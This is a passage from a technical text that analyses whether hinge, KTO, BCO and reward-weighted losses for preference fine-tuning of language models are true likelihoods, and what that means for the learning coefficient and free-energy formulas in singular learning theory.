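If the supervised examples came from a separate data set, and their loss were a plain sum over tokens, the combined loss would be an exact likelihood of both data sets. ORPO instead uses each chosen response twice, once as an input to the comparison term and once as an outcome in the supervised term. The supervised term fits the distribution of chosen responses, tilted by averaging the loss over tokens, while the comparison term fits the odds with which people choose between two responses. A policy that matches both exactly will rarely exist, so relatively finite variance again has to be proved separately.

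## Hinge losses on preference pairs

A hinge loss stops pushing the scores of two responses apart once the chosen one leads by a set margin. If s is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is max(0, 1 − s). It falls linearly to zero at s = 1 and stays there, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss −log σ(s) keeps falling as s grows. The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, and statisticians have tried several times to interpret it as a likelihood.

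Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, brought it to preference data for language models. For a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, their loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x)) − α log π(y_ref|x),

with the margin δ set to 1. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on a target y_ref, and it keeps the policy close to its starting point without a frozen reference copy. One version trains directly on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The other samples eight summaries of each post from the frozen supervised model and lets a ranking model run a knockout tournament, which gives seven pairs per post. The independent unit is then the post, not the pair. A policy with 770 million parameters, trained in this second way, won 66 per cent of human comparisons against a 6-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. Its summaries were slightly longer,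 and at equal length the two were about as good.

Hinges are still in use. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, giving the preference term max(0, 1.5 − s) σ(−2.5(s − 1)), and adds two terms that stop the probabilities of both responses from collapsing.

### No scale makes the hinge a likelihood

Let s now be the score of response A minus that of response B. The loss is max(0, 1 − s) if the annotator chose A and max(0, 1 + s) if the annotator chose B. Multiply the loss by any scale c ≥ 0 and give the two labels any positive weights a and b. The weighted sum of exp(−c × loss) is

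- (a + b)e^(−c) at s = 0,
- a + be^(−2c) at s = 1,
- ae^(−2c) + b at s = −1.

If the sum is the same at all three scores, the average of the last two values equals the first, so (1 + e^(−2c))/2 = e^(−c). Dividing by e^(−c) gives cosh c = 1, whose only solution is c = 0, which removes the loss. With a margin of δ, the same argument at 0, δ and −δ gives cosh(cδ) = 1.

In SLIME's preference term, the loss for choosing A stays at zero once s exceeds 1.5, while the loss for choosing B keeps rising. The weighted sum therefore keeps changing, so the term is not a conditional log-likelihood. The same argument rules out any loss that is flat beyond a margin on one side and still rising on the other.

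### Sollich's missing probability

Sollich (2002), in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*, starts from the same failure. He sets the probability of each label to κ exp(−C × hinge), where C is the scale and κ = 1/(1 + e^(−2C)) is the largest constant that keeps the total from exceeding one. For C = 1 the result is:

| Score s | Probability of A | Probability of B | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
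| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| very large | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |

Sollich first assigned the missing probability to a third answer, "don't know". Franc, Zien and Schölkopf (2011), in *Support Vector Machines as Probabilistic Models*, object that the probability of this answer is lowest at the edge of the margin and rises again as the classifier becomes more confident. Sollich notes in *Probabilistic methods for Support Vector Machines* that when C is below log 2, the two labels have a larger total probability inside the margin than far outside it, so "don't know" is less likely when the two scores are equal than when they are far apart.

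The 2002 paper instead treats the missing probability as the chance of starting over. It generates a data set by drawing a parameter from the prior, then an input and a label for each example. A restart discards all of these and begins again with a new parameter. This gives exactly the hinge-loss posterior. But parameters that put many scores inside the margin rarely get through n draws without a restart, so the effective prior contains a factor raised to the power n, whereas Watanabe's theorem needs a prior that stays fixed as n grows. The restarts also make the input distribution depend on the parameter. For preference data, this would mean that the trained policy influenced which pairs the annotators had been shown.

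The simpler remedy is to divide by the sum over the two labels. Sollich rejects it because the resulting loss is no longer a hinge loss. Between s = −1 and s = 1, the resulting probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2Cs)), which is a Bradley–Terry model with its scores multiplied by 2C. Outside that range, the log-odds rise half as fast. If 75 per cent of annotators choose A and C = 1, the best score is 0.55, compared with 1 under the hinge loss.

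He insisted on normalisation because he wanted to choose C by maximising the evidence, the total probability of the data, whose negative logarithm is the free energy. On average, the normalised evidence is highest at the true C, but the unnormalised evidence generally isn't. In a toy problem with a true C of 2, the normalised evidence peaked near 1.8. Comparing unnormalised free energies across hinge losses with different scales or margins needs the same care, but comparing two regions under one loss does not.

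### A pseudo-likelihood and a joint likelihood

Polson and Scott (2011), in *Data Augmentation for Support Vector Machines*, keep the unnormalised factor exp(−2 × hinge) and call it a pseudo-likelihood. They prove that it is a mixture of normal curves:

exp(−2 max(0, 1 − s)) = ∫₀^∞ (2πv)^(−1/2) exp(−(1 + v − s)²/(2v)) dv.

Once v is given, the exponent is quadratic in s. If s is linear in the parameters and the prior is normal, one can alternate between sampling the parameters from a normal distribution and sampling v. The sampler therefore needs no gradient at the corner. But the formula only makes the posterior easier to compute. The two factors for the binary label still do not sum to a constant. Polson and Scott acknowledge this, and mention that dividing by the sum would give an actual likelihood with a different estimator. *Mean field variational Bayesian inference for support vector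 machine classification* (2013) also acknowledges this, but then writes the pseudo-likelihood as an ordinary probability for the rest of the paper.

Franc and colleagues do obtain an exact likelihood, by treating the input as part of the outcome. Their score is linear, s = τ⟨u, x⟩, where u is a unit vector and τ is fixed. They multiply exp(−loss/2) by a weight h(x) that depends only on the length of x. Rotating u then has the same effect as rotating the inputs, which does not change the sum over labels and integral over inputs. This total is therefore the same for every u, which satisfies the normalisation test with h(x) as the weight.

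A reward model could meet these requirements if it trained only a last linear layer on frozen features, with a weight vector of fixed length and with x the difference between the features of the two responses. If τ is trained too, the normalising constant depends on it and has to stay in the loss, as with the variance in a Gaussian model. The model also makes the strong assumption that, apart from the effect of u, the distribution of the inputs is the same in every direction. There is no reason to expect this of feature differences from a language model. The argument does not extend to SLiC-HF, because a whole network has no rotation that plays the same role.

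### An outcome that never occurs

Sollich's "don't know" outcome works like the third outcome that earlier let the loss 1 − p pass the test. Adding such an outcome makes any non-negative loss on k possible labels a formal NLL. Each label gets probability exp(−loss)/k and the extra outcome gets the rest, so the NLL of an observed label is the loss plus the constant log k.

Realisability is again the difficulty, because a source that never produces the extra outcome belongs to the model only if some parameter gives that outcome probability zero. With Sollich's constant, this happens only at scores of 1 and −1, where the labels have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for C = 1, or 0.75 and 0.25 for C = ½ log 3 (about 0.55). But C is the same for every pair, so the model contains the source only if annotators agree to the same extent on all pairs. On real preference data they do not, so we cannot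 use realisability to derive relatively finite variance.

One can choose the weights with the source in mind. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe such a construction by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen. In the notation used here, it gives outcome y the probability

q(y) exp(−c f(y, w)),

where q is the true source, f is the excess loss over the best parameter w₀ and c is a positive scale. At w₀ this is exactly q. If the total never exceeds one, an extra outcome can take the remainder, and the model contains the truth. The earlier argument then works with an inequality in place of an equality. The mean of exp(−cf) is at most one, so the mean of cf is at least the mean of cf + exp(−cf) − 1, which for bounded f is at least a fixed multiple of the mean of f².

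Writing the hinge loss as a formal likelihood does little to establish whether the free energy formula holds. That depends on whether the loss is analytic and whether it has relatively finite variance, a condition on how noisy the loss is near its minimum. The hinge can satisfy either condition without the other.

### A minimum shaped like a V

Suppose that a model has one parameter, a constant score s, and that annotators choose A 75 per cent of the time. The expected hinge loss is

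L(s) = 0.75 max(0, 1 − s) + 0.25 max(0, 1 + s).

This equals 1 − s/2 for s between −1 and 1, and (1 + s)/4 for s above 1. The minimum is 1/2, at s = 1, and the excess loss K rises linearly on both sides, with slope 1/2 to the left and 1/4 to the right. The scores with K < ε lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 4ε, an interval of width 6ε, so λ = 1.

Near its minimum, the logistic loss exceeds its minimum value by about 0.094(s − log 3)², so the corresponding interval is about 6.5√ε wide and λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the interval is 0.0006 wide for the hinge loss and 0.065 wide for the logistic loss.

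The hinge's minimum is at s = 1 for any agreement strictly between 50 and 100 per cent, so its position carries little information about the level of agreement. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, conclude from this that minimising the hinge cannot correspond to fitting a probability model. Duarte Silva (2025), in *Probabilistic Vector Machines*, still treats the lack of reliable confidence measures in classical support vector machines as the problem to solve.

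An LLC sampler would give the correct value here if its steps were small enough. Under the density exp(−nβK), the excess loss follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(nβ), apart from a negligible correction far from the minimum, so the estimator returns 1. At n = 1000 and β = 1/log n, typical distances from the minimum are 0.014 on the left and 0.028 on the right, compared with a standard deviation of 0.19 for DPO's logistic loss. Step sizes tuned on DPO would therefore overshoot the V-shaped minimum.

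SLiC-HF's supervised term can raise λ. Take the three responses A, B and C from the DPO example, with A and B compared as above and supervised targets spread evenly over all three. The hinge alone fixes π(A)/π(B) at e and leaves π(C) free, so λ = 1. With α below about 3.2, the minimum stays at the hinge's corner and the supervised term fixes π(C) at 1/3. The loss is quadratic in that direction, which adds 1/2 and brings λ to 3/2, more than half the number of parameters. With a larger α, the minimum moves off the corner to a smooth part of the loss, and λ is 1.

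SLIME's preference term switches in a similar way as agreement varies. With a constant score and the settings from Afanasyev and Iov, when fewer than about 82 per cent of annotators agree, the minimum lies on a smooth part of the loss and λ is 1/2. Above that level, the minimum moves to the corner and λ is 1.

### Where the standard proof breaks

Watanabe's proof begins by finding coordinates in which K is a product of even powers. This requires K to be analytic, and the V-shaped K is not. If an analytic K of one variable has an interior minimum, its Taylor series there starts with an even power, so λ is at most 1/2 and the theorem cannot give the V's value of 1.

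The next step is to write the excess loss f on each outcome as √K times another analytic function. A central limit theorem then shows that sampling noise contributes a random term of the same size as nK where the posterior concentrates. In the V example, f and K are both proportional to the distance from the minimum. The posterior has width 1/n, and the noise over that distance is only about 1/√n, so it vanishes as n grows instead of converging to a random limit.

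The free energy formula nevertheless holds here, by direct integration. If a share p̂ of the n labels favours A, with p̂ strictly between 1/2 and 1, then

F_n ≈ n L_n(1) + log n − log(1/(2p̂ − 1) + 1/(1 − p̂)) − log φ(1).

The coefficient of log n is 1, as the volume law predicts, and the third term tends to −log 6. Sollich found the same pattern when he approximated the evidence of a support vector machine. The usual quadratic expansion fails for training points exactly on the margin, where the leading terms are linear. Each such point contributes a factor 1/α + 1/(C − α), where α and C − α are the slopes on the two sides of the corner.

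The integration works because we can cut the line at s = 1 and integrate over each half separately. A language model with a maximum length has finitely many prompts and responses, so in principle we could cut its parameter space the same way, along the surfaces where some pair is exactly at its margin. The loss would be analytic on each piece, but the theorem would need to be extended to odd powers at the edges. Clipping in PPO creates the same kind of corner in the loss.

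With many different pairs, the corners tend to average out. Suppose the score is w + x, where x is a known offset for each pair, spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, and agreement is 75 per cent throughout. Each pair's loss has its corner at a different w, so the average has a smooth minimum at w = 7/6. Near the minimum, the excess loss is 0.375(w − 7/6)², so λ is back at 1/2. Relatively finite variance also holds, with a ratio that tends to 4/3. The loss on a single outcome is still not analytic, but the theory's conclusions may hold anyway, since the sample median also minimises a sum of losses with corners and still has an approximately normal distribution under mild conditions. If x takes only N evenly spaced values, the average loss is piecewise linear, with pieces of width about 1/N, and the posterior becomes narrow enough to resolve them only when n exceeds roughly N². For preference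 data in which prompts hardly ever repeat, the relevant value is therefore λ = 1/2.

One can also smooth the loss itself, as *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) does because its method for setting the scale needs first and second derivatives. An analytic choice is (1/k) log(1 + e^(k(1 − s))), which is SimPO's loss with a margin of 1 when k = 1 and approaches the hinge as k grows. It stays within (log 2)/k of the hinge. But for a constant score and 75 per cent agreement, λ is 1/2 for every finite k and 1 for the hinge. At k = 100, the smoothing starts to affect the posterior only when n reaches several hundred, and below that the posterior behaves as if λ were 1.

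In *Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification*, Gold and Sollich extend the probabilistic framework to the squared hinge loss and openly leave it unnormalised. For scores between −1 and 1, this loss is identical to IPO's with a target margin of 1. With 75 per cent agreement, its minimum is therefore at s = 1/2, away from any corner, and λ is 1/2.

### Even splits and unanimous labels

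In the V example, relatively finite variance holds easily. At distance t to the left of the minimum, the mean of f is t/2 and the mean of f² is t². The second divided by the first is 2t, which shrinks to zero as t does. In general this ratio is t/(2p − 1), where p is the share of annotators who choose A. If 51 per cent choose A, the ratio reaches 100 at s = −1.

The condition fails when the two labels are equally likely. The expected loss is then 1 for every score s between −1 and 1, so all these scores are optimal, but they give different losses on individual labels. Relative to s = 0, the excess loss is −s for one label and +s for the other, so its mean is zero and its mean square is s². The construction of Grünwald and van Ommen also fails, because the total probability is cosh(cs), which exceeds one for every positive c whenever s ≠ 0.

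The effect on the free energy is large. The optimal scores fill an interval, so the volume law gives λ = 0 and predicts no growth beyond the term nL_n(w₀). But if one label occurs D more times than the other, moving the score from 0 to the end of the interval that favors the more common label lowers the total loss by D. D averages about 25 for 1000 labels and grows as √n. The logistic loss avoids this problem on the same data, where it gives a regular model with its minimum at s = 0 and λ = 1/2.

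Unanimous labels also give a flat region, but it is harmless. If everyone chooses A, the hinge loss is zero for every s ≥ 1, so the excess loss and the noise are both zero in this region, and λ is 0. Watanabe's theory has no counterpart to this case, because an analytic function that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere.

In SLiC-HF's tournament version, the preference labels are close to unanimous, because a fixed ranking model ranks the same two summaries the same way each time. A policy that separates every pair by at least the margin has zero hinge loss, so only the supervised term distinguishes between such policies. If the best fit to the supervised targets separates every pair by more than the margin, the whole objective has the same λ as supervised fine-tuning.

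## KTO

Chatbot users rarely compare two answers to the same question. They more often give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss for such data, called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). Each example has a prompt, one response and a label, "desirable" or "undesirable". It would be easy to write down a conditional likelihood for the label given the prompt and response, but Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose a different loss.

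### Utility instead of likelihood

For a response y to a prompt x, let

r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and p = σ(β(r − z₀)).

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref), the policy's divergence from the reference policy. The loss is

- λ_D(1 − p) if the label is "desirable",
- λ_U p if the label is "undesirable".

The weights λ_D and λ_U are fixed positive numbers, both 1 by default, and have nothing to do with the learning coefficient λ.

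The shape comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, care less about each additional unit, and feel losses more strongly than gains. Their 1992 formula raises the gain or loss to a power, typically 0.88, and multiplies losses by about 2.25. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power with a sigmoid, which is numerically more stable, and replaced the loss factor with the two weights. They usually recommend giving desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, so little loss aversion remains.

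*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* introduces an objective meant to maximise the utility of the responses, not the likelihood of people's preferences. The paper also acknowledges that a value function for money is almost certainly wrong for text.

### A sigmoid without a logarithm

If p were the probability of the label "desirable", the NLL would be −log p for one label and −log(1 − p) for the other. KTO's loss is linear in p instead. To pass the normalisation test, it would need positive weights a and b for which

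a e^(−λ_D) exp(λ_D p) + b exp(−λ_U p)

is the same for every p. This is impossible, because the functions exp(λ_D p), exp(−λ_U p) and 1 are linearly independent on any interval. One can also see it from the shape of the curves: both terms curve upwards, so their sum does too and cannot be flat. Rescaling the loss only rescales λ_D and λ_U. With both equal to 1, KTO's loss is one minus the probability of the actual label, the first example of a loss that failed the test.

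Dropping the logarithm moves the minimum to an extreme, as it does with the −p loss in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose people mark one response desirable 70 per cent of the time, and hold z₀ fixed. With equal weights of 1, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4p, so KTO pushes p towards 1, while binary cross-entropy settles at p = 0.7. If z₀ = 0 and β = 0.1, the response is already about 4,800 times as likely as under the reference policy when p = 0.7, and KTO keeps raising its probability beyond that.

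KTO's loss also has a different geometry from cross-entropy. If u = β(r − z₀) is the only parameter and is restricted to the interval from −10 to 10, cross-entropy has a quadratic minimum at u = 0.85, so λ = 1/2. KTO's minimum is on the boundary, at u = 10, and λ = 1. Cross-entropy has its minimum on the boundary only when all the labels agree.

With unequal weights, KTO raises p if the share of the response's labels that are desirable exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), and lowers it otherwise. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. At a ratio of 1, the threshold equals the share of desirable labels in the whole data set. If that share is 80 per cent, KTO lowers p for our example response, which has 70 per cent desirable labels.

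For a response exactly at the threshold, the expected loss is the same for every p, but the loss on each label changes with p. Relatively finite variance then fails, as it did for the hinge with evenly split labels. It can hold away from the threshold. In the 70 per cent example, the mean square of the excess loss is at most 2.5 times its mean.

### A reference point from the rest of the batch

The second failure concerns independence and would remain even if KTO used logarithms. The exact divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) depends only on the prompt and the weights, so with it the loss would still be a sum over examples. But computing it requires sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the next example's response, average log(π/π_ref) over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Every example in the batch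 shares the resulting z₀, so each example's loss depends on the other examples.

Changing one response therefore changes the loss on the other examples in its batch, so the total loss is not a sum over independent draws. If the batches were fixed before training, each batch could count as one draw, and 64,000 examples in batches of 32 would give n = 2,000. Reshuffling the data between passes changes which examples share a batch, so the batches can't be counted this way either.

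The cut-off at zero also puts a corner in the loss. At the reference policy, where training usually starts, every log-ratio is zero, so the loss for every batch has a corner there, and averaging over batches does not smooth it out.

Training also treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient, although z₀ changes with the weights. The resulting update is generally not the gradient of any function of w, because its matrix of derivatives is not symmetric. Estimating an LLC therefore requires fixing z₀ first, so that there is a single loss to measure.

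Setting z₀ to zero throughout removes all of these problems except the missing logarithm. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest doing this when KTO follows supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, because their estimate of z₀ then soon approaches zero anyway.

### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the same labels as KTO but put a logarithm in the loss. If s = βr is the score of a response, the binary classifier optimisation (BCO) loss is −log σ(s − δ) for a desirable response and −log σ(δ − s) for an undesirable one. For any δ fixed in advance, the label probabilities σ(s − δ) and σ(δ − s) sum to one, so the loss is an exact conditional negative log-likelihood.

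Jung and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy of a desirable response with score s₁ and an undesirable one with score s₂ is always above the DPO loss for the pair. If people label the two responses independently, the model gives "first desirable, second undesirable" the probability σ(s₁ − δ)σ(δ − s₂). Dividing this by the total probability that exactly one response is desirable gives σ(s₁ − s₂), the DPO probability. The gap between the cross-entropy and the DPO loss is therefore minus the log of that total. It is smallest when δ lies halfway between the two scores, which is why BCO sets δ to the midpoint between the average scores of desirable and undesirable responses.

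Unlike DPO, cross-entropy with a fixed δ determines the probability of each labelled response. The DPO example had three responses, A, B and C. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and δ = 0, if people mark A desirable 60 per cent of the time and B a third of the time, and never see C, the only optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33, and λ = 1. DPO fixed only the ratio of A to B, which left the probability of C undetermined and gave λ = 1/2.

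BCO's moving δ restores some of this freedom. If the probabilities of all labelled responses fall by the same factor, δ falls with their scores and the loss does not change. In the example, λ returns to 1/2. With many prompts, BCO leaves one direction of constant loss for the whole data set, while DPO leaves at least one for every prompt.

In practice, BCO computes δ as a moving average over other examples, so δ depends on those examples and their labels. As in KTO, the loss terms for different examples are therefore not independent, but BCO does include the logarithm that KTO lacks. Training δ as an ordinary parameter, like the intercept in logistic regression, would give an exact log-likelihood that is a sum over examples.

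Using a single δ for all prompts can also make the model unrealistic. Suppose people like every response to one prompt 75 per cent of the time and every response to another 25 per cent of the time. A policy that stays at the reference predicts the same share for both prompts. The policy can fit both shares only by moving probability to or from responses that nobody labelled. DPO avoids this problem because any term that depends only on the prompt cancels within a pair of responses.

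An earlier version of the BCO paper reweighted the undesirable examples so that both labels had the same mix of prompts. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2 per cent with plain cross-entropy, 13.8 with the moving δ, and 16.2 with both the moving δ and the reweighting.

### Does the logarithm hurt?

In the most direct test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over UltraFeedback, a data set of preference pairs, splitting each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example. One variant replaced 1 − p with −log p, and another removed z₀. All scores are percentages.

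| Benchmark | KTO | With −log p | Without z₀ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 53.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 52.6 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 44.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 30.9 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 29.0 | 36.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.5 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 7.8 |

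Using the logarithm lowers the score by 11 points in maths and 9.4 in reasoning, but raises it by 5.4 on TydiQA. The variant with −log p scores close to DPO on every benchmark, as one might expect from the link between the two losses.

KTO has less of an advantage in later comparisons. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with three random seeds each, and used GPT-4o as the judge. On two sets of preference pairs, KTO and plain cross-entropy both improved on supervised fine-tuning but generally did worse than DPO, while BCO did about as well as DPO. On HelpSteer2, which has helpfulness scores, they labelled responses with the top score as desirable and all others as undesirable. BCO beat DPO on this dataset with all four models, but KTO beat DPO only with the small ones.

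*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) tuned β separately for each method and found no consistent winner between KTO and DPO. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, KTO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (5.98 against 5.52) but lower on both AlpacaEval 2 win rates (17.4 against 18.4 per cent, and 14.6 against 19.8 per cent).

### Ignoring labels that look wrong

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain KTO's results partly by noise in the labels. As with the −p loss, the gradient with respect to u has size p(1 − p) times the weight, so a label that strongly contradicts the current policy has almost no effect. Such a label may be a mistake, but they acknowledge that it may also be correct and hard to learn, in which case KTO underfits.

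This protection starts late, because if z₀ = 0, p is 1/2 at the reference policy and every example, mislabelled or not, has the largest possible gradient. With β = 0.1, p falls to 0.01 only when the response is about 10²⁰ times less likely than under the reference policy.

KTO's minimum can also be robust to flipped labels, because with equal weights its losses for the two labels add up to a constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that losses with this symmetry are robust to flipped labels in preference pairs, even if one label flips more often than the other. For single responses, the symmetry protects only against flips that are equally common in both directions. If 20 per cent of labels flip, our response gets 62 per cent desirable labels instead of 70. KTO still pushes p to 1, while cross-entropy settles at 0.62. KTO's excess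 loss is multiplied by 0.6, as if there were 40 per cent less data.

One-sided labelling errors can reverse KTO's direction. If people mark 30 per cent of desirable responses undesirable and never make the opposite mistake, a response with a true desirable share of 70 per cent gets only 49 per cent desirable labels, and KTO pushes p to 0. Cross-entropy settles at 0.49, which is too low but still above the 0.42 it would reach for a response with a true share of 60 per cent.

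A likelihood can also discount suspicious labels, so noise is not a reason to give it up. If labels are known to flip 10 per cent of the time in both directions, the probability of a desirable label is 0.1 + 0.8p, as in RE-PO's model of unreliable annotators. At p = 0.01, the gradient for a desirable label is then 0.07, compared with 0.99 for plain cross-entropy and 0.01 for KTO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when people disagree about two responses, DPO's optimal policy can favour the minority's choice, while a KTO update always moves towards the majority's. This compares DPO's optimum with a single step of KTO. DPO's first step from the reference policy also moves towards the majority's choice, and its optimum can favour the minority's choice only if the reference policy already did, as in Yang and colleagues' example.

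Two 2026 experiments tested this kind of training on labels whose errors were mostly in one direction. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended KTO to use labels for each function in a program as well as for the whole program. Training on labels from unit tests worked better than ordinary KTO. When a language model judged the functions instead, it marked too many of them as failures, and training on its labels made the models worse.

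In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write like a particular user. They labelled that user's texts desirable and other people's undesirable, although much of what other people write would also suit the user. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's output and what the user actually wrote.

| Task | KTO | BCO | Supervised, user's texts only | Corrected BCO |
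|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.353 |
| Forum topics | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.539 |

BCO beat KTO on every task, and also on a second measure, ROUGE-L. The two methods differ in both the logarithm and the reference point, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of either. KTO did worse than using no undesirable examples, which is evidence against the idea that it simply ignores wrong labels. Both methods also did worse when Ma and colleagues took the undesirable texts from the users most similar to the target, where more of the labels are wrong.

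The corrected version estimates how much the users' preferences overlap and subtracts the expected effect from BCO's loss. As in robust DPO, the corrected loss is no longer a negative conditional log-likelihood. For a desirable label, exp(−loss) now grows without bound as p approaches 1, so no weights can make its sum over the two labels constant.

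## Reward-weighted log-likelihood on fixed data

Some data sets give each response a numerical reward instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A simple way to use the reward is to multiply the response's log-likelihood by a weight that grows with it. For a response y to a prompt x, the loss is

−s log π(y|x,w),

where the weight s ≥ 0 depends on the reward but not on the parameters w. The responses come from a fixed source μ(y|x), such as human writers, another model or a frozen earlier copy of the policy.

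The idea comes from robotics, where *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) turned a control problem into regression with weights derived from rewards. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses two regressions. The first fits a function V(x) that predicts the reward, and the second fits the policy with weights exp((r − V(x))/β), where r − V(x) is the advantage and β sets how sharply the weights favour high rewards. Weighted supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to language models, and filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

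### Filtering

Suppose a program checks each response separately and we keep only those that pass. The kept responses are independent draws from a new distribution, in which y has probability proportional to μ(y|x) times the chance that y passes. The loss on these responses is ordinary cross-entropy, so it is the exact NLL of the kept data, and n is the number of responses kept.

When the filter compares responses with each other, the ones it keeps may not be independent. The rejection-sampling method in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) samples four answers to each maths problem and keeps those with the highest reward, so the independent unit is the problem rather than the answer. Keeping the top tenth of a data set also makes each decision depend on the other scores. But if there are no ties, the responses above the cut-off are, given the cut-off,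 independent draws from the distribution above it.

If the program never passes a wrong answer, the new source gives wrong answers zero probability, so the loss has no finite minimum, as with unanimous labels.

### Repeated examples and fractional weights

As in supervised fine-tuning, giving a response a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times in the data, and the copies are not independent. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) build such weights for robot control by combining the top 10, 5 and 2 per cent of recorded trajectories, so a trajectory in the top 2 per cent appears three times.

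On the original data, unequal weights fail the normalisation test because the sum of exp(−loss) over responses is not constant. Take two responses, A and B, with weights 3 and 1, and let p be the probability of A. The sum is p³ + (1 − p), which is 0.625 at p = 1/2 and 1 at p = 1. Rescaling the loss by c > 0 and giving the outcomes positive weights a and b changes the sum to ap^(3c) + b(1 − p)^c. This equals b at p = 0 and a at p = 1, so it can be constant only if a = b. Near p = 0, the first term then rises by ap^(3c) and the second falls by about acp. These changes cancel only if c equals both 1/3 and 1, which is impossible, so no choice of c, a and b makes the sum constant.

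### The likelihood of a reweighted source

The failure matters less than it did for KTO, because the logarithm is still there. Averaged over the source, the weighted loss for one prompt is

−Σ_y μ(y) s(y) log π(y) = −S Σ_y μ_s(y) log π(y),

where S is the mean weight and μ_s(y) = μ(y)s(y)/S. As Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, this is the cross-entropy between the reweighted distribution μ_s and the policy. It is S times the population NLL of data drawn from μ_s, so the best parameters and λ are those of a true likelihood. With many prompts, the weights also change the mix of prompts, since a prompt whose responses earn high weights counts for more.

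Relatively finite variance also carries over if the weights are bounded. If f is the excess NLL, the weighted excess loss is sf. Its mean square is at most the largest weight times the mean of sf², and that mean is S times the mean of f² under μ_s. If the policy can match μ_s, the usual argument for likelihoods bounds the mean of f² by a multiple of the mean of f, both under μ_s. The resulting constant can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, exponential weights can differ by a factor of up to e^20, about 500 million, and a few responses may dominate the loss at any realistic n.

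For advantage-weighted regression, the reweighted source is a familiar one. The factor exp(−V(x)/β) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from μ_s, leaving

μ_s(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the optimum of the RLHF objective, with the data source as the reference policy. If the policy can match it at every prompt, errors in V's reward predictions don't change the optimum. For a more limited policy they do, because they change how much weight each prompt gets. Fitting V to the same data also makes each response's weight depend on the other responses. Fitting V on separate data and then freezing it avoids this.

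DPO can reach the same optimum from comparisons, but it does not determine the probability of a response that never appears in the data, whereas the weighted likelihood pushes that probability to zero.

### Gradient variance and curvature

Suppose μ produces A and B equally often, and the weights are again 3 and 1. The reweighted source is 75 per cent A, so the optimum is p = 0.75, and λ = 1/2.

The probability of A is p = σ(u), where u is the log-odds of A. The gradient of the loss with respect to u is −3(1 − p) when the response is A and p when it is B. At the optimum, these are −0.75 and 0.75, with mean zero and variance 0.5625. The curvature (the second derivative of the expected loss) is 2p(1 − p) = 0.375. For an ordinary likelihood with data drawn from the 75 per cent source, the variance and the curvature would both be p(1 − p) = 0.1875.

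The variance and the curvature differ because the weight s is squared only in the variance. If the policy can match μ_s, the variance is the mean of s²g² and the curvature is the mean of sg², where g is the gradient of the unweighted NLL at the optimum. They are equal under filtering because each weight is 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change it.

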